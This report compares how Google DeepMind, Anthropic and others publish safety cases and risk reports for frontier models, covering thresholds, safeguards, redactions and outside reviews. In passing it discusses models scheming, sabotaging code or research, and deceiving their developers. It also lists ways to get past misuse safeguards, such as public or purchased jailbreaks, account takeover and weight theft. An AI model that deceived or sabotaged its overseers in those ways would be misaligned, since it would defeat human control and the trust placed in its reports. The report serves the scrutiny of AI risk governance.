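On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. It released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the experts get access through Google's Fairwind Program and that the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

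Version 3.1 allows for this kind of release because the number of people with access is a factor in residual risk. But if those people use the model without its usual restrictions, Google needs the same kind of evidence about vetting and account security as OpenAI does for Daybreak Blue. The limited release does not by itself show that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, since Google also takes precautions below that level.

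Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both capabilities and safeguards in one document. It first spends about 34 pages assessing the model's abilities in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. A separate eight-page part on misuse covers which harmful requests the safeguards catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Google tested resistance to jailbreaks for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. None of the headings in these parts uses the term "safety case", though a safety case could appear under another name or in an internal document.

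The report also covers loss of control. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though parts of the work were becoming automated. On 10 November, Google made Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the family, available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Google publishes more than its framework requires. Google DeepMind says its safety reports contain full evaluation results and mitigation plans, which its model cards summarize. But version 3.1 of the framework does not commit the company to publishing safety cases or any other report on a model. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments.

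### The published safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case on scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who control it. The researchers argue that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth as good as the best humans' to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. They then tested for those abilities, and Google reused the tests for Gemini 3 Pro.

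This is an inability argument, so it resembles Anthropic's Capability Report more than a Safeguards Report. It does not show how Google would argue that its filters and monitoring make a dangerous model safe to release, which is what the framework requires at a misuse CCL.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell whether Google had used it to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. They recommended that reviewers ask which decisions a safety case is meant to support. A safety case can be useful research either way, but it constrains a company only if someone must accept it before a release.

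### Who approves the safety case

Google's description of who approves a safety case has become less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework listed three councils as examples of bodies that could approve a response plan: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. But it did not specify which body would approve a safety case. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not name any councils.

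Version 3.1 added a section on governance that is only one paragraph long. Google writes that it has clearly defined responsibilities and procedures for escalating problems, but does not describe them. The GovAI analyst objected that readers cannot learn who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The analyst also criticised the limited role of outsiders, because Google may involve external experts "as needed" but does not explain when it would do so or what information they would receive.

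Google's framework leaves the final decision inside the company, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies do, but unlike them it does not identify who makes it. This omission matters more for Google because its framework sets no fixed standard for acceptable risk. When a model reaches a CCL, the main check on a weak safety case is the judgement of an unnamed body.

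## Anthropic's replacement of the two reports with a single Risk Report

Anthropic gave up its two separate reports sixteen months after introducing them. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. The company still issues a system card with each new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first of the new reports, states in a footnote that Risk Reports now generally contain what used to be in the Safeguards Report.

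### What a Risk Report contains

For each threat, Anthropic must describe how the harm could come about, what its models can do and how they behave, what protections it has and how well they work, and how much risk remains. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The first report covered four threats:

| Threat | Finding about Claude Opus 4.6 | Main protections | Remaining risk |
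|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Probably has no dangerous goals and cannot deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence | Internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Far from fully automating the work | Monitoring of research abilities, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | High levels of knowledge | ASL-3 protections | Very low but not negligible |
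| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The case on novel weapons is effectively an inability argument, because monitoring a model's capabilities doesn't stop anyone from using them. The same is largely true of the case on automated research. Only the sections on sabotage and known weapons combine substantial evidence about both capabilities and safeguards.

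The old reports had no section for weighing risks against benefits. In February Anthropic concluded that its work so far would "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI. Anthropic wrote about four pages on these benefits and less than one on the overall risk and the final judgement.

In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy changes in its protections and any missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety improvements. It must explain decisions to start using certain powerful models internally between reports, and discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable.

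### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. It had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but the total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

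This reason explains why Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but not why it replaced two reports with one. A company could drop a unilateral promise and still assess capabilities and safeguards in separate documents.

Anthropic also wrote that it could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections a more capable model would need. It had found lists of required controls too rigid, so for future models it now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. This bears more directly on the format, because a Safeguards Report argued that protections met a fixed standard, and Anthropic no longer writes such standards for future levels of capability. Anthropic does not make this connection in the policy.

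On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. For this reason it had already promised to write a "sabotage risk report" on every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Those reports may have been a template for the Risk Report, but the only evidence is their timing and similar subject matter.

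Anthropic gave only a brief explanation for combining the two reports. It wanted to show how capabilities, threats and protections fit together, and how it reached its view of the overall risk. It does not criticise the separate reports in the new policy.

### Old and new rules compared

| | October 2024 policy | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Capability Report before the release of a notably more capable model; Safeguards Report if the capability case failed | Every three to six months, whatever the release schedule |
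| Approval | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two officers, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead |
| Publication | A summary without sensitive details | A public version of the whole report, with redactions |
| Outside review | Comments from experts, mainly to improve future methods | Full review if a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions, or if the trust requests one |

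Under both versions, Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures.

The change in timing matters most. The Capability Report was part of the decision to release a model, but Anthropic can now release a model months before the next Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide on release plans, but they no longer need a full written case on a model unless it is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

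Anthropic also no longer has to strengthen its protections whenever it cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold. Instead, it has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets its own recommendations. It commits to delaying its work if necessary only if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections.

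Version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other situations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

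Anthropic has also loosened the rules for internal criticism. Version 3.0 assigned this criticism to separate reviewers, much as a separate team had criticised the Capability Report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Version 3.4 (July 2026) requires only "comprehensive internal feedback".

### Updates between reports

If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next Risk Report. For a model that it uses only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly" in both cases.

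Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, is an analysis of this kind. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would have to speed up work on its protections to keep risks low. It also admitted to errors that it did not consider a significant safety risk for this model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable ones.

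Since July, each Risk Report has had a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change to avoid having to add very recent developments at short notice, but it means a report can be out of date sooner, especially if the next one is six months away.

### Redactions and the trust's power to request a review

Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect people's privacy. Since version 3.4, it must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Version 3.4 also dropped the requirement to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must see the complete report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

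This second change weakens a check on the company, because fewer employees can now object to redactions. Anthropic expects employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. A report counts as significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully assess its conclusions from the public version. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can make that judgement.

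In a mandatory review, the reviewers receive the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though different reviewers may cover different sections. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions are reasonable. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

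Version 3.2, of April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* said that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and recommended that it request one next time.

### Known weapons in the February report

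The section on known chemical and biological weapons is the clearest example of how Anthropic joined the two subjects. It starts with the threat, then gives the capability evidence, the safeguards and a combined assessment under separate headings. These are the main new capability results for models under ASL-3 protections:

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 89% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | ASL-3 threshold of 80% |
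| Long virology task 2 | 91.2% (Opus 4.6) | ASL-3 threshold of 80% |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% (Opus 4.6) | 22.1% for human experts |

Anthropic did not repeat the weapons-planning trial or the expert red-teaming on Opus 4.6, and instead reused its results from Claude Opus 4. It applied ASL-3 protections to any model about as capable as Opus 4 or better, and saved the expensive trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This is an efficient way to choose between two levels of protection, but the report has no direct evidence of how much more the newest model could help an attacker, and therefore of how strong the safeguards need to be.

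The capability part ends with much the same doubts about what the scores mean as Anthropic had raised for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and with uncertainty about how skilled attackers would be.

The safeguards part covers the classifiers and then the bug bounty, which now paid up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak and attracted more than 100 active hackers a month. It also covers exemptions from the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users were also exempt, as were users of a product for classified government networks. Anthropic had placed less emphasis on the slower classifiers that checked for jailbreaks afterwards, because they had not been useful enough in practice.

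In the combined assessment, Anthropic judged that its ASL-2 models added little risk even if attackers had full access to them, an argument based on capability alone. For the ASL-3 models, it kept the assumption from its 2025 Safeguards Report that a non-expert would need help over weeks or months. It considered eight ways a non-expert could get that help, one of which it redacted. These included using a publicly known jailbreak, buying a secret one, taking over a trusted account and stealing the weights.

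That assumption connects the two kinds of evidence because it determines how much harm a short-lived jailbreak could do. Neither the capability scores nor the jailbreak tests establish it, so combining the documents did not strengthen this part of the argument.

Anthropic also checked its 2025 prediction about how often a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available. By February 2026, it had gone more than six months without knowing of one. However, it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its bounty hunters and outside testers found. It also admitted that it might have found no universal jailbreaks in private forums only because it had not got into the right ones.

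Anthropic concluded that its ASL-3 models might have reached the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough. It rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible", both for what its own models added and for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. It did not calculate this rating from the capability and safeguards results. Readers can follow the reasoning but cannot tell how much the rating would change if the model were twice as helpful or jailbreaks took twice as long to fix.

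### What changed in the August report

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the most serious disclosure, in the weapons section, was that the classifiers had not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026.

The February assessment fell within that period. Anthropic's public list of exemptions that month did not include contractors, although Anthropic had redacted part of the passage. The gap weakens a conclusion that depended on the classifiers, though it does not show that anyone used those chats to plan an attack. Two separate reports would not have prevented the mistake, since Anthropic published its 2025 Safeguards Report in the month the gap began. But the new policy required Anthropic to report noteworthy departures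 from the practices it had described, and a regular report gave it a place to do so.

Anthropic also raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low. The report covered a model that Anthropic called Model 2 and did not plan to release.

The way Anthropic argued about misalignment had changed too. In February it made four claims about Opus 4.6's abilities and behaviour, described its protections separately, and then assessed eight pathways to harm. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the protections are part of the argument itself, which has eight claims:

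| Claims | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably lack strong hidden abilities |
| 2–4 | The models' known and unknown tendencies towards harmful behaviour pose little risk |
| 5–6 | Protections would probably, or in some cases only "somewhat likely", prevent a catastrophe |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model is low |

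The capability evidence therefore comes mainly under the first claim and the safeguards evidence under the fifth and sixth. The claims in between involve evidence about what the models tend to do, which fits neither a Capability Report nor a report on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic then combines the claims to assess each pathway and the overall risk. It also includes Claude's review of the argument, though a model's review is weak evidence about whether such models might deceive their developers.

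This lets a reader dispute a particular claim, which makes it much closer to a safety case than the February weapons section. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the weapons part of the August report as less formal.

### METR's reviews

METR examined the automated research section of both Risk Reports, with access to non-public material each time. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This was a criticism of the report's argument, and the conclusion could still be right.

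METR was more favourable about the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can therefore be right about the overall risk but wrong about whether its models have crossed a threshold, which is a reason to report the two findings separately even in a joint document.

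The review appeared on 5 November, almost three months after the Risk Report. On the same day METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the study have the judgement of an independent group that saw the evidence, but they cannot check it themselves.

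### How system cards record threshold decisions

Anthropic still reports its findings on individual models in system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but judged it below "CB-2", which concerns novel ones. It also judged the model well below its own engineers at AI research.

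The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, shows that the research threshold has become hard to apply. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

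The two statements are compatible because the threshold no longer depends only on what a particular model can do. It can also be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible major cause. In the policy's example, if a normal year brings a 9x gain in effective compute, a year at double the rate would bring 81x, as much as two normal years.

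Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Suppose progress without AI's help had fallen to 3x a year and AI brought it back up to 9x. AI would be adding the equivalent of an extra year of research at the slower rate, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It argued that progress might only be continuing at the same pace, while the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

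The November decision also leaves unclear whether Mythos 5.2 can trigger a mandatory outside review. A model is "highly capable", and can trigger such a review, if Anthropic concludes that "it crosses the threshold" for automated AI research. Read literally, this might not apply to Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic found that the company had met the threshold but the model had not. Yet Anthropic wrote that it intended the threshold to reflect its definition of highly capable models, which suggests that the review should apply. The trust could avoid the problem by requesting a review of the next report.

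### Reactions to the rewrite

Mowshowitz approved of Anthropic's decision to report both its absolute risk and the risk it adds to what others already pose. This improves on the old reports, because a company that reports only added risk could use its rivals' models to make its own look harmless. He was less happy with the coverage date, saying that a month's delay now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. The Mythos 5.2 case supports that concern, since Anthropic's position on the research threshold changed within a single reporting period.

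Other critics were more concerned about the promises Anthropic had dropped. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a public statement against the company on 18 November, the day before its stock market listing. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Neither keeping the two reports nor improving the reporting would answer that objection.

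### Joint reports elsewhere

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also covers capabilities and safeguards in a single report. Developers that sign its safety chapter must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a covered model on the market. In it they describe the model's capabilities, the results of their risk assessment and their safeguards, and justify their decision to accept the remaining risk. They submit the report to the EU's AI Office. Unlike Anthropic's Risk Report, it covers a particular model and is prepared before release, so it is tied more closely to the release decision than Anthropic's report is under the company's new schedule.

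In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that US federal law require developers to publish the same combination of documents that Anthropic does: a safety framework, a system card with each covered model or major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months.

OpenAI and Google have combined capabilities and safeguards less fully than Anthropic. Their recent public documents, such as the GPT-6.2 system card and the Gemini 4 Argon report, cover the two together, but under their frameworks both companies still assess them in separate steps.
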